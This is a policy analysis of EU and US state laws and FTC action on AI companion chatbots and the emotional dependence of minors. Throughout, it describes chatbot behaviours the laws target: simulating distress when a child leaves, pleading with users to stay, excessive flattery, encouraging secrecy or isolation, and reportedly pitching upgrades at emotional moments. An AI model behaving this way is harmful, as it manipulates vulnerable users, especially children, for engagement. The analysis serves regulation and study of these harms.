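On 26 November 2025, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on the protection of minors online with 483 votes in favour (European Parliament, *Protection of minors online*, 2025). It called for a common minimum age of 16 for social media, video-sharing platforms and AI companions, but would let children aged 13 to 16 use them with parental consent (European Parliament, *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*). The resolution has no legal force, since only the Commission can normally propose EU legislation.

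The European Commission (2026) welcomed the resolution in its formal reply. Then, in July 2026, a report that the Commission had ordered recommended that children under 13 have no unsupervised access to social media or other digital services, including AI companions. According to MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026), the report also proposed shifting the burden of proof so that providers would have to show that their products are safe for minors.

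The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* ("Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy") takes up the idea of an age limit for certain social networks and video-sharing platforms, where it would stop children under 15 from opening accounts on their own. For companions and chatbots, it proposes rules on design instead.

Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, questions whether this difference fits how children use AI. In June 2026 the polling company YouGov surveyed 970 French children aged 11 to 17 for *interface*, a think tank. Of the 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, while parents estimated that 26% did. Among users of that age, 14% said they confide in AI. That figure probably rests on a couple of dozen children, and confiding is not dependence. Still, the survey gives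 reason not to rely on parents to notice it.

### What Article 14 would prohibit

Article 14 contains the rules on companions. Article 14(1)(a) would require providers of AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that are accessible to minors to avoid design features and system behaviours that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) gives the most detailed analysis of the article.

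Almost every part of that phrase matters.

- *Design features and system behaviours.* A streak counter is a design feature. A character's habit of telling a child that it missed her is a behaviour, even if nobody at the company wrote the line. A provider could not defend itself by pointing out that the model came up with it.
- *Simulate interpersonal relationships.* A child who cannot stop extending a fantasy plot, and feels little for its characters, is probably outside the rule, because no simulated relationship is keeping her there. On the other hand, a chatbot need not call itself a friend to be covered. Roeingh points out that replies which are consistently empathic, agreeable and human-like can feel like a relationship anyway.
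- *Likely to create.* As with California's proposed ban on excessive sycophancy, nobody has to find a dependent child. But likely in whom? Roeingh notes that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently, and a lonely 17-year-old may differ from a cheerful one just as much.
- *Emotional dependencies.* Roeingh finds the boundary between attachment and dependency anything but clear in practice. A child may confide in a companion, return to it and find it comforting with no obvious harm.

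For Roeingh, the grey area begins when a companion acts upset as the child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable, or draws the child away from other people. These examples are useful because an inspector could look for them in transcripts. But they are all forms of manipulation, and a child can become dependent without being manipulated. If regulators enforced Article 14 only against the obvious cases, it would in practice be a ban on emotional manipulation of minors.

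As worded, Article 14 would allow a chatbot to be a child's friend if its provider can show that the friendship is not of a kind likely to make the child dependent. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the rule more broadly when presenting the proposal. According to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, she said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, which would reduce the risk of emotional dependence. China bans virtual partners for minors based on the chatbot's role, whereas the EU proposal would apply the same test to an AI boyfriend and an AI best friend. The EU approach seems more sensible in principle but much harder to apply.

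The proposal defines AI companions and general conversational chatbots separately. Roeingh thinks the boundary between them is hard to predict but hardly matters, because both carry the same duties. The proposal therefore avoids the Chinese Measures' uncertainty about general-purpose chatbots, but a company that makes a homework helper would still have to consider whether its product counts as a general conversational chatbot.

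### The limit on memory

Article 14(1)(b) would restrict persistent memory by barring companions and chatbots from using information from a minor's earlier conversations, or analysis derived from it, in later ones, except where necessary for safety. The rule would therefore cover stored summaries and profiles as well as the original messages. According to Roeingh, the reasons for the restriction in Recital 32 are that persistent memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and can reinforce harmful patterns of interaction over time.

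Of all the duties in the article, this is the easiest to check. An inspector can open a child's account, mention a dog called Bruno, come back the next day and ask about the dog. No theory of dependence is needed. The exception covers cases such as a child who talked about suicide the night before, where forgetting would be dangerous. (Whether limiting memory reduces dependence, and what else it costs, is a question about evidence that the legal text cannot settle.)

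Roeingh describes the restriction as a default in one place and a prohibition in another. If it is a default, its effect depends largely on who may change it, since a teenager who has spent months building up a character is likely to switch memory back on right away. The rule also depends on where one conversation ends and the next begins, which is unclear on the many companion apps where a user returns to a single thread for months. A provider might argue that the whole thread is one conversation.

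The exception also means that a company has to keep children's messages, or at least something derived from them, so that the companion can recall a suicidal message when it matters. The article would therefore limit what a companion appears to know about a child more than the data the company holds.

### Assessing the risk, and watching for it afterwards

The Commission would require providers to assess a product's risks to children in general before releasing it, then monitor those risks to check whether the assessment was right. China had planned to make providers assess each user's dependence, but dropped that requirement.

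Roeingh asks how a provider can test for a harm that may emerge only over time. A companion tells a child that it missed them, promises always to be there and encourages them to come back when they feel misunderstood. None of this looks harmful in a single test conversation, but over months it may lead the child to rely on the companion at the expense of other people. Dependence would therefore be most likely to show in monitoring after release.

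Micro and small enterprises would be exempt from that duty. (EU law generally counts a business as small if it has fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million.) The exemption makes sense as relief from paperwork, but staff numbers are a poor guide to risk here, because a small team can build a companion on another company's model and reach a great many teenagers. The team would still have to avoid dependence-creating designs and assess the risks in advance, but it would not have to check the actual effects afterwards.

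A further set of rules would cover chatbots embedded in social networks, video-sharing platforms and games. Platforms could not activate these chatbots automatically, display them prominently or encourage minors to use them, and would have to make opting out easy. The rules would affect products such as Snapchat's My AI, which many children came across because it appeared in an app they already had. They would also apply regardless of whether anyone is dependent.

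### Responses to the KIDS Act

Children's organisations have broadly supported the proposal. Eurochild, a network of them, called it a necessary step. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (7 December 2026) welcomes the decision to put companions and general chatbots in one framework. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, agrees that existing EU law does not adequately deal with emotional dependency or with harmful replies to a child in crisis. It makes five recommendations about Article 14 and the provisions that determine its scope, and says that the protections should be clearly defined, independently verified and enforceable in practice.

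Independent verification would substantially change a duty this vague. A company that assesses its own product has an incentive to conclude that its users are attached rather than dependent, and outsiders could not easily show that it was wrong. But an auditor would need a definition of dependence to apply. Without one, the auditor might only confirm that the company had written an assessment.

Roeingh's most technical objection is that Article 14 does not expressly address model training, which can produce the agreeable, empathic manner that makes a chatbot feel like a friend. This omission is perhaps less serious than it seems, because the article covers a system's behaviour whatever its origin. The more practical difficulty is that a start-up that rents a model from a large laboratory would be responsible for behaviour that it did not train and can only partly change through instructions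 and filters.

The KIDS Act was still a proposal in early December 2026. Parliament had earlier voted for an age limit of 16, which suggests that some members will try to add one for companions. That limit would make the test in Article 14 matter much less for anyone under 16.

### The Digital Fairness Act, and what it would add for adults

Article 14 is not meant for the widower or the man who keeps reinstalling his app, since both are adults. The Digital Fairness Act might help them. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling, with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add a chapter of new digital rules. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission could then investigate some large cross-border cases itself and impose fines of up to 6%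 of worldwide annual turnover.

Consumer law protects people when they make a "transactional decision". Article 3(3) of the proposal clarifies that this includes continuing to use a service, which could matter a great deal for companions. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes this as codifying an interpretation of the existing directive that has already emerged, so current law may already partly cover such decisions. If a companion pleads with a user who wants to log off, and he stays, it has influenced a transactional decision even though he spent nothing. A regulator would not have to show significant harm, as it would under the AI Act, or an unreasonable decision, as it would under China's ban.

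Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. A rule in the Digital Services Act has similar wording but binds only platforms, and it is uncertain whether that rule covers a companion in its own app. Article 10 would remove this uncertainty by binding every trader with an online interface. It is less clear whether a character's messages are part of the "interface" or are the service itself.

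An annex would also ban certain manipulative designs in all circumstances, with no need to prove harm. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*, which summarises press reports about a leaked draft, lists ten. Several seem to fit companions, though they were probably aimed at shops and subscriptions: constantly pressing consumers to change a choice they have already made, presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, and showing notifications that falsely suggest somebody has contacted the user. The last might cover a morning message from a fictional girlfriend, though the argument is weaker because the user knows that she is software. The Commission could add designs to the list without new legislation, so it could settle such questions one at a time.

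Article 5(3) of the proposal also broadens the idea of a vulnerable consumer to include people affected by a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair their judgement. A recent bereavement could easily qualify, though ordinary loneliness might not be grave enough. The wording is still more open than the AI Act's list.

Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, observe that the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that the main remedy for adults is an off switch for addictive features. According to the Chinese newswire Cailianshe, which drew on press accounts of the leaked draft, these features included autoplay, streak rewards and notifications unrelated to anything the user had done. Adults would also have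 been able to stop an AI system from simulating a personal relationship to encourage continued interaction.

It is easy to picture such a switch in a general-purpose chatbot, where the user changes a setting and the assistant stops asking how their day was. In a companion app, the simulated relationship is the product, and it's hard to say what would be left without it. The switch resembles the separate controls that Cui Jingzi proposed in China. It would suit the widower if he ever felt he was overdoing it. For someone who has lost control of his use, it is not much better than deleting the app, because he can reverse either step.

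Domínguez de Olazábal advises European Digital Rights, a network of civil-rights groups. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes much of the proposal but objects, on similar grounds, that it leaves too much responsibility with users.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a Washington think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation of technology companies, makes the opposite complaint. Patrick Grady, its head of European tech, calls addictive design a "made-up category". He argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and cannot be diagnosed, and that the Commission cited no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction. Defining addictive features as those that lead to "compulsive" or "excessive" use could mean that books and television also count as addictive.

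ITIF is right about the diagnosis, and its point also applies to chatbots. But a consumer law can let people turn off a design feature without a diagnosis, just as it can let them cancel a gym membership without proof that gyms are harmful. The objection about definitions is more serious. If "excessive" means more than is good for the user, someone has to decide how much that is. Nguyen and colleagues refused to define overreliance by intensity because of this problem. The objection would matter most if regulators used the concept to ban designs rather than make them optional.

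The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the measures would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. Cailianshe reports yearly compliance costs of €678 million. These figures cover everything from subscription traps to loot boxes, so they don't measure what the rules on simulated relationships alone would achieve.

The German government had objected before publication. It wanted the Commission to amend the existing consumer directives and said the Commission had not sufficiently shown the need to turn one of them into a regulation. Parliament and the Council had not taken positions by mid-November, and the rules would apply only twelve months after the law enters into force. The Digital Services Act took almost two years from proposal to adoption. If this law takes as long, the off switch would become available to European adults in late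 2029.

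## How have US states written dependence into law?

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists the laws of California, Hawaii and New York as already in force. The laws of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. In the autumn, California and New York each added a second, much stricter law to protect minors.

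Many more bills failed. Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) counts about 100 chatbot bills during the year, of which 16 became law. (The 16 presumably include laws on chatbots that pose as therapists, which several states regulate separately.)

According to IAPP's *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (2026), the twelve laws are more alike than different, and this is true of their structure. Each imposes a few duties towards all users, usually to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to respond properly to talk of self-harm, and most add protections for minors. But the laws treat dependence very differently. Oregon and Colorado restrict what a chatbot may pretend to feel. Washington restricts tactics that prolong an emotional relationship, and California restricts encouraging a child to rely on a chatbot for emotional support. New York goes furthest,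 by banning most imitation of a relationship with a minor.

### New York's list of unsafe features

New York's first law on AI companions, from 2025, gives users of every age the same protection. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI and must have a protocol for those who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The law does not limit how affectionate a companion may be, even with minors.

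Governor Kathy Hochul signed the second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026), on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It prohibits operators from offering minors any of twelve "unsafe AI companion features". Four concern the promotion of suicide, drugs or disordered eating; encouragement of secrecy or isolation; sexual content; and engagement that overrides safety guardrails. The other eight concern ways a chatbot resembles a person or a friend.

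Despite its title, the act covers more than companion apps. It applies to any generative AI system, such as ChatGPT, that people can write or speak to and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. It exempts chatbots for customer service and for research or technical assistance, but only if they cannot respond on other topics, so general-purpose chatbots are not exempt.

The act bars a chatbot used by a minor from suggesting that it is human, alive or able to feel human emotions, or that it is a fictional character with any of these traits. A teenager therefore could not roleplay with a chatbot playing Romeo, even if she had no feelings for the character, so the act also covers compulsive roleplay.

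The chatbot also may not state or imply that it has a personal relationship with the user. Saying "I'm your friend" clearly breaches this clause. The clause also covers professional relationships and authority figures, so a chatbot that introduces itself as a child's maths tutor may breach it too.

The act classifies personal opinions and emotional appeals as unsafe, even if the child asks for them. If a fourteen-year-old asks which of two songs is better, the chatbot may presumably describe both but not state a preference. The same clause covers emotional appeals, such as pleading with her not to log off.

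The act treats flattery and sycophancy as unsafe in any amount but defines neither. A chatbot may reply to a child who says she is sad, but it may not bring up her feelings unprompted or question her about them beyond a direct response.

Under the limit on memory, a chatbot may not use information about a child's health, well-being or other personal matters if the child supplied it more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. The second condition will often matter more, since a child who closes the app at lunch and reopens it after school has probably begun a new session, though the act doesn't define the term. Unlike the EU's proposal, the clause has no exception for safety, even for what a child said about suicide the night before.

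The act does not use the word "dependence". Offering the features violates the act regardless of their effect on the child, so the act prohibits a great deal of harmless conversation. The attorney general may also extend the list, without new legislation, to any other design feature that simulates companionship.

Under the act, an operator may offer the features only if it has used an approved method to establish that the user is not a "covered minor", meaning someone it actually knows to be under 18. A company that checks nobody's age would therefore have to remove the features for everyone, even if it knows of no users under 18. Until more detailed rules exist, a company may accept a user's own statement about her age only if she says she is a minor. It must also offer a method that either avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous. The widower can keep his companion as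 it is, but he has to show that he is an adult.

The attorney general enforces the act and can seek up to $25,000 per violation, the return of profits, and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. The act doesn't specify whether a violation means a message, a child or a feature. If a chatbot sends one flattering message to each of 1,000 children, the maximum penalty could be $25,000 or $25 million.

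### How the New York bill changed

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), as Senator Gonzalez introduced it in January, would have barred a minor's chatbot from using "I", "my" and "me" to describe itself. A homework helper, for example, could not have written "I can't open that file". The bill would also have barred chatbots from presenting themselves as any character. The final act covers only characters who are human, alive or have human emotions, so a cartoon robot that makes no claim to feelings might now be lawful.

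The legislature also removed the right of injured people to sue. Under the January text, if a user harmed himself after a chatbot encouraged him to, a court would have presumed that the chatbot caused or contributed to the injury unless the defendant showed otherwise. Victims could have sued the chatbot's developer as well as the business that offered it. The final act is aimed at operators and the people who control them. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) points out that this could be hard on businesses that rent their chatbots from others, because they may have little insight into the product's design or control over it.

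Some changes made the bill broader. The January text prohibited flattery only where a chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety, but the final act dropped that condition. A chatbot could probably have told a boy that his ordinary poem was wonderful under the January text, but probably can't under the final act. The final act also narrowed the exemption for customer service chatbots by requiring that they be unable to discuss anything else.

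### California's SB 243 and its successor

California's SB 243 became law on 13 October 2025, according to CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025), and none of its duties concerns dependence. Besides the suicide protocol and the three-hour reminders for minors, the law requires a warning that companions may not suit some minors and, from July 2027, annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

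In 2025 California legislators also passed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept minors away from any companion that was foreseeably capable of, for example, encouraging a child to self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it but promised to work on another bill. Early in 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI jointly proposed a ballot measure on chatbots, then halted it after child-safety and civil-society groups objected that the legislature should write the rules. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1119 builds on that measure. Senator Padilla, the bill's author, argued that companions hold young people's attention at the expense of their real relationships.

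SB 1119 became law on 10 September 2026 under the short title "Adam's Law", which refers to Adam Raine. Most of its duties apply from 1 July 2027. The final text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, differs considerably from the version the Assembly committee analysed in the summer.

The bill centers on "covered harm" caused by a child's use of a companion. This includes foreseeable physical or financial harm, serious invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. Dependence is not listed, and would count only if it amounted to severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child". That phrase may exclude the unusually lonely or anxious children who are in most danger. Legislators removed an earlier general duty to ensure that a companion posed no unreasonable risk of covered harm to a minor. Operators now have to instead assess the foreseeable risks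 and take reasonable measures against them.

The California law comes closer to addressing dependence in a list of fourteen behaviours that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent when chatbots talk to children. One is "encouraging reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support", though reliance is much weaker than dependence. Under this rule, a chatbot could comfort a child but not encourage her to make a habit of coming to it for comfort. It could presumably say "That sounds horrible" but not "come to me whenever you're upset". It is unclear whether the rule would allow "I'm always here if you want to talk".

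The list also includes claiming to understand the child through a special relationship, simulating romantic interest and claiming to feel emotion. The companion may not encourage the child to hide her use of it from her parents.

The June version banned "excessively sycophantic" replies, based on their likely effect on the user's autonomy. In the final law, legislators replaced this with "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". The new wording is easier to check but covers less. For example, a chatbot that agrees with a girl who says all her friends secretly hate her is being sycophantic without praising her.

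#### Time and memory

Unless a parent changes the settings, a companion must switch off push notifications and limit a child to one hour per session and two hours per day. The settings can't be changed if no parent's account is linked to the child's. The daily limit covers all the companions one operator controls, so a child who has used up her two hours can move to another company's app.

Persistent memory must also be off by default, with exceptions such as safety and the user's preferences. The rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. They can return to an old conversation as long as the operator doesn't use it to build a lasting profile. The law also seems to allow memory by default for them if the operator has effective controls to prevent its safety measures from weakening. The June version would have gone further by deleting children's conversations within 48 hours by default.

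An operator that doesn't determine users' ages must apply the children's protections to everyone. A company could therefore limit the widower to two hours a day rather than ask his age, and it could lift the limits only once it actually knew he was an adult.

As written, SB 1119 may leave children without either SB 243's special protections or their replacements for the first half of 2027. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminder, and sets no later date for the deletion. California statutes ordinarily take effect on 1 January, but the replacement protections start in July.

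#### Assessments, audits and penalties

Before releasing a new or substantially modified companion, an operator must assess its risks to children and summarise the results for each covered harm. It must cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted and, if it relied only on public benchmarks, justify doing so. The June version would have required annual assessments that considered data from actual use. The final law's list includes no such requirement, an awkward omission because dependence may take months to develop.

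Independent auditors must check operators' compliance, starting by 2029 and generally every two years. Operators with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. That exemption probably covers most specialist companion apps, so until then the audits would apply mainly to makers of general-purpose chatbots. Operators have to publish only a high-level summary of each audit. The attorney general can demand the full report for cause but must keep it confidential. Legislators dropped an earlier plan to give researchers access to anonymised audit data.

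Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Counting by child avoids the uncertainty in New York's penalty. Children who suffer actual harm can sue too, but emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. The fifteen-year-old who has dropped her friends for an AI character might not meet that test if she feels content.

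### Whose dependence? Washington, Oregon and Colorado

Washington's statute comes closest to banning companions from making children emotionally dependent. *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) names "emotional dependency" as a danger in its opening findings. Its binding provisions require reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause a companion to start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. Examples include prompting the minor to come back for companionship, praising them excessively to foster attachment, imitating romance, and acting hurt or abandoned when they want to leave. The bill passed 74 to 21 in the House and 43 to 5 in the Senate.

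Another example covers outputs designed to promote isolation from family or friends, exclusive reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, "or similar forms of inappropriate emotional dependence". This gives a court two examples to reason from, though not a full definition. The word "inappropriate" implies that a child may be emotionally dependent on a chatbot in an appropriate way, which most people would probably call attachment. Because the outputs must be "designed" to promote dependence, a company could argue that its companion became a child's only source of comfort without anyone having designed a reply for that purpose.

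Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) addresses chatbots that claim to depend on the user. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from making statements that "simulate emotional dependence on the user", such as telling a child it would be lost without her. Such statements are a form of manipulation, and the rule applies whether or not the child depends on the chatbot.

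The clause is also ambiguous. It belongs to a list of statements that would make a reasonable person think they were talking to a human. If a listed statement counts only when it would have that effect, a companion could say "I'm only a program, but I need you" without breaking the rule. If every listed statement counts automatically, the same sentence breaks it. The second reading seems more natural, because otherwise the list would add very little.

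Oregon has two other rules that address dependence without naming it. A companion may not give minors rewards or affirmations to reinforce their behaviour or maximise their time with it, whether or not the rewards come unpredictably, as slot machine payouts do. When a minor wants to end a conversation, use the companion less or delete their account, the companion may not respond with unsolicited messages of simulated distress or otherwise try to make them feel guilty.

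Oregon defines a companion much more narrowly than New York does. Oregon's law covers only systems that simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters, and all three are required. A general-purpose chatbot that never asks unprompted emotional questions may therefore fall outside the law. New York forbids chatbots to remember minors' personal matters or ask minors unprompted emotional questions, so a chatbot that complied with New York's act for its young users would arguably no longer be a companion under Oregon's law.

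Colorado's law, HB 26-1263, resembles Oregon's. Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), the official summary, describes a duty to prevent "statements that simulate emotional dependence" and a ban on points or rewards that encourage minors to engage. The summary does not specify whose dependence is meant. As in Oregon's law, it seems to be the chatbot's, since a child's dependence on a chatbot would be real, not simulated. The Department of Law describes the duty a little more broadly, to include responses that simulate emotional dependence "or isolation from real-world supports".

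| Law | Chatbots it covers | Users it protects | Duty closest to dependence | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Everyone, with extra duties towards known minors | None; notices and a suicide protocol | Injured people |
| California SB 1119 | Same as SB 243 | Minors, or everyone if the operator does not determine age | Reasonable measures against encouraging emotional reliance; limits on memory and time | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents |
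| New York S9051-B | Almost any generative chatbot | Minors, and anyone whose age the operator has not checked | Do not offer twelve listed features | Attorney general |
| Washington HB 2225 | Human-like and able to sustain a relationship | Known minors, and users of chatbots aimed at minors | Reasonable measures against manipulative engagement | Attorney general and injured consumers, under the Consumer Protection Act |
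| Oregon SB 1546 | Simulate a relationship through memory, emotional questions and personal dialogue | Users whom the operator knows or has reason to believe are minors | Reasonable measures against simulated dependence, rewards and guilt | Injured people |
| Colorado HB 26-1263 | Open to the public and mainly simulate human conversation | Known minors; operators must estimate age | Measures against simulated emotional dependence | Attorney general |

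Most of these laws use the phrase "reasonable measures", which makes a large practical difference. In Washington, a company that has properly tested and filtered its companion may have a defence if the companion still tells one child that it misses her. New York's act has no such qualification. A company there could perhaps argue that a single stray reply isn't a "design feature", but the act applies to features that produce a forbidden output "at any point" during an interaction.

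### Connecticut's test, and the remaining states

According to Tobey and colleagues, Connecticut bars anyone from offering an AI companion to a minor if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. The state's list of these interactions is broader than in other states and includes offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions.

The test covers what the product is capable of doing, so a regulator wouldn't have to find a child to whom the harmful thing had happened. Foreseeability depends on what the provider should have known, so a company that never tested its product couldn't plead ignorance. Taken literally, the test is extremely demanding, because a language model can produce almost any kind of text if someone pushes it hard enough, and every provider knows that. Courts may therefore have to read "capable" as something like "capable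 in ordinary use", or few general-purpose chatbots could be offered to minors. California's AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed, used much the same test.

Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Hawaii also give minors extra protection. Tobey and colleagues say the states usually require reasonable measures against sexual content, rewards that maximise engagement, and emotional manipulation and dependency. Their example of the last, a chatbot discouraging a child from seeking an adult's help, also concerns the chatbot's conduct.

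These states differ more clearly in scope. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, like Colorado and Connecticut, cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, whether or not it sustains a relationship. Hawaii has no exception for business chatbots, so even a bank's customer-service bot may need a suicide protocol. Georgia requires operators to estimate users' ages, but only in proportion to the risk that minors will reach features that may generate sexual content. The operator of a companion that is affectionate but never sexual might therefore have little duty to check users' ages.

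### Objections to the wording

The Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy think tank, warned early in the year of a regulatory patchwork. Its paper *The Chatbot Moment* points out that bills define "chatbot" in very different ways, so the same product may be covered in one state and not in the next. Among the enacted laws, New York's covers a chatbot that has no memory and never brings up the user's feelings, but Oregon's does not. A national company may well design its product for the strictest state, so New York's law could affect teenagers in Texas.

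The other common complaint is that the wording is vague. In *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended*, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argued that phrases such as "suggestive dialogue" and "excessive praise" are subjective and would leave companies guessing how to comply. Both phrases remained in the final law. The foundation also worried that extra duties towards known minors would push companies to collect more personal data or restrict lawful services for everyone.

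Washington prohibits "excessive praise" only when it is designed to foster attachment or prolong use, so a company's own instructions and tests would often show whether its chatbot's praise was prohibited. The objection to the term is still partly fair, because a chatbot's maker can't easily tell how much praise a regulator would consider excessive, and a teacher who tells a shy pupil that her essay is brilliant may be exaggerating for good reasons. New York bans all flattery, a rule that is simpler to state but probably harder to obey.

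The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called the bill an important step in the right direction but opposed it unless amended. By July its coalition was calling the bill's duties overly prescriptive and burdensome. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected to the overlap with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network said the costs would fall disproportionately on start-ups. The final law removes much of the overlap and postpones audits for smaller companies. Some children's groups had wanted a stronger bill.

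A legislature can't fully satisfy both complaints. If it lists forbidden behaviours, companies know what to avoid but must build many specific controls, and a companion can still make a child dependent in a way that nobody thought to list. A broad phrase such as "inappropriate emotional dependence" covers unforeseen cases but leaves companies unsure what is forbidden. New York's legislature tried to address this with a detailed list that the attorney general can extend.

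### Colorado's attempt to fill in the details

Colorado is trying to settle what its law means by writing regulations. The attorney general's office published draft rules on 11 August 2026, issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a public hearing on 26 October. Operators' main duties begin on 1 January 2027 and annual reporting starts in July, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Submits Comments to Inform Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Rulemaking*.

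Rule 11 of Colorado's August draft covers minors. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), which explains the draft, says the rule clarifies how officials will judge an operator's measures against simulated dependence and isolation while leaving room for different methods. The duty applies to "formulating, structuring, or optimizing" a response, so it could cover the instructions and training behind a companion's clingy messages as well as the messages themselves.

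The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) define a continuous interaction as one that continues despite temporary pauses and may run across several threads or chatbot profiles. If a teenager left one character for another, the operator couldn't avoid reminders by treating each character separately. The same definition would help in New York, where the memory limit depends on where a session ends.

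The August draft is far more precise about suicide than about dependence. Any method an operator uses to measure suicidal ideation must have scientific support for its reliability and validity, and the draft names several established questionnaires. The general definitions do not include emotional dependence, probably because no questionnaire for it is as well established.

*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) is the US Chamber of Commerce's response to the October draft, which also covers a separate law on automated decisions. The Chamber welcomed several changes but wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of companies' duties. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objects that this promise isn't binding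 and that the office gave no examples of such violations. The privacy group EPIC, together with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay, asked for stronger rules.

A July fiscal note from the Colorado General Assembly (2026) estimated that the law would require no additional state spending or staff in this budget year or the next. The attorney general's existing employees will therefore have to decide what counts as simulated emotional dependence and identify it in Colorado teenagers' conversations.

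## What have US federal authorities, courts and other countries done?

The United States has no federal law on emotional dependence on chatbots, though members of Congress have introduced bills. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, is still studying AI companions. Bereaved families have gone further in private lawsuits, arguing that dependence was a predictable result of how companies designed their chatbots.

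### The Federal Trade Commission

In January 2025 three advocacy groups (the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project) asked the FTC to investigate Luka, the developer of Replika. According to Encode, they relied on the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices. The groups allege that Luka's advertising promised therapeutic benefits without clinical evidence and used testimonials from people who do not exist, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025). They also argue that Replika's design induces emotional dependence, mainly by making the chatbot seem as human as possible.

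Examples in the complaint include two sales tactics (Chow, 2025, *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint*). The complaint alleges that Replika sent blurred "romantic" pictures that led to an offer of a paid subscription when users clicked on them, and that it suggested upgrading at especially emotional or sexual moments in a conversation. An investigator could check for both tactics in the app. The claim about dependence is harder to prove, because the complaint says the design deceives people into unhealthy attachments, and plenty of people become attached to chatbots they know are software. The FTC could punish fake testimonials without ruling on attachment, much as Italy fined Luka for breaching data protection law.

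In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about their chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies (the developer of Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Luka was not on the list. The FTC said that chatbots that communicate like a friend may lead people, especially children and teenagers, to trust them and form relationships with them. The commission used its power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose, so receiving an order does not imply wrongdoing.

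In its *Order to File a Special Report* (2025), the FTC asks companies about "negative impacts", meaning any actual or potential adverse effect of a chatbot's replies, design or use, including "extended or excessive use". The order does not define dependence, but the term "negative impacts" is broad enough to include it. However, a company that never looked for dependence will have little to report on it.

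The usage data may be more informative. For each month since January 2022, companies must give the median, 75th and 95th percentiles of sessions per day, minutes per session and minutes per day, separately by age group. The 95th percentile is useful because an average would hide a small group of teenagers who talk to a character for six hours a day. Companies must also describe any features likely to lengthen conversations and hand over research on whether their products harm users. Outsiders rarely see such figures, though hours of use are only an indirect sign of dependence.

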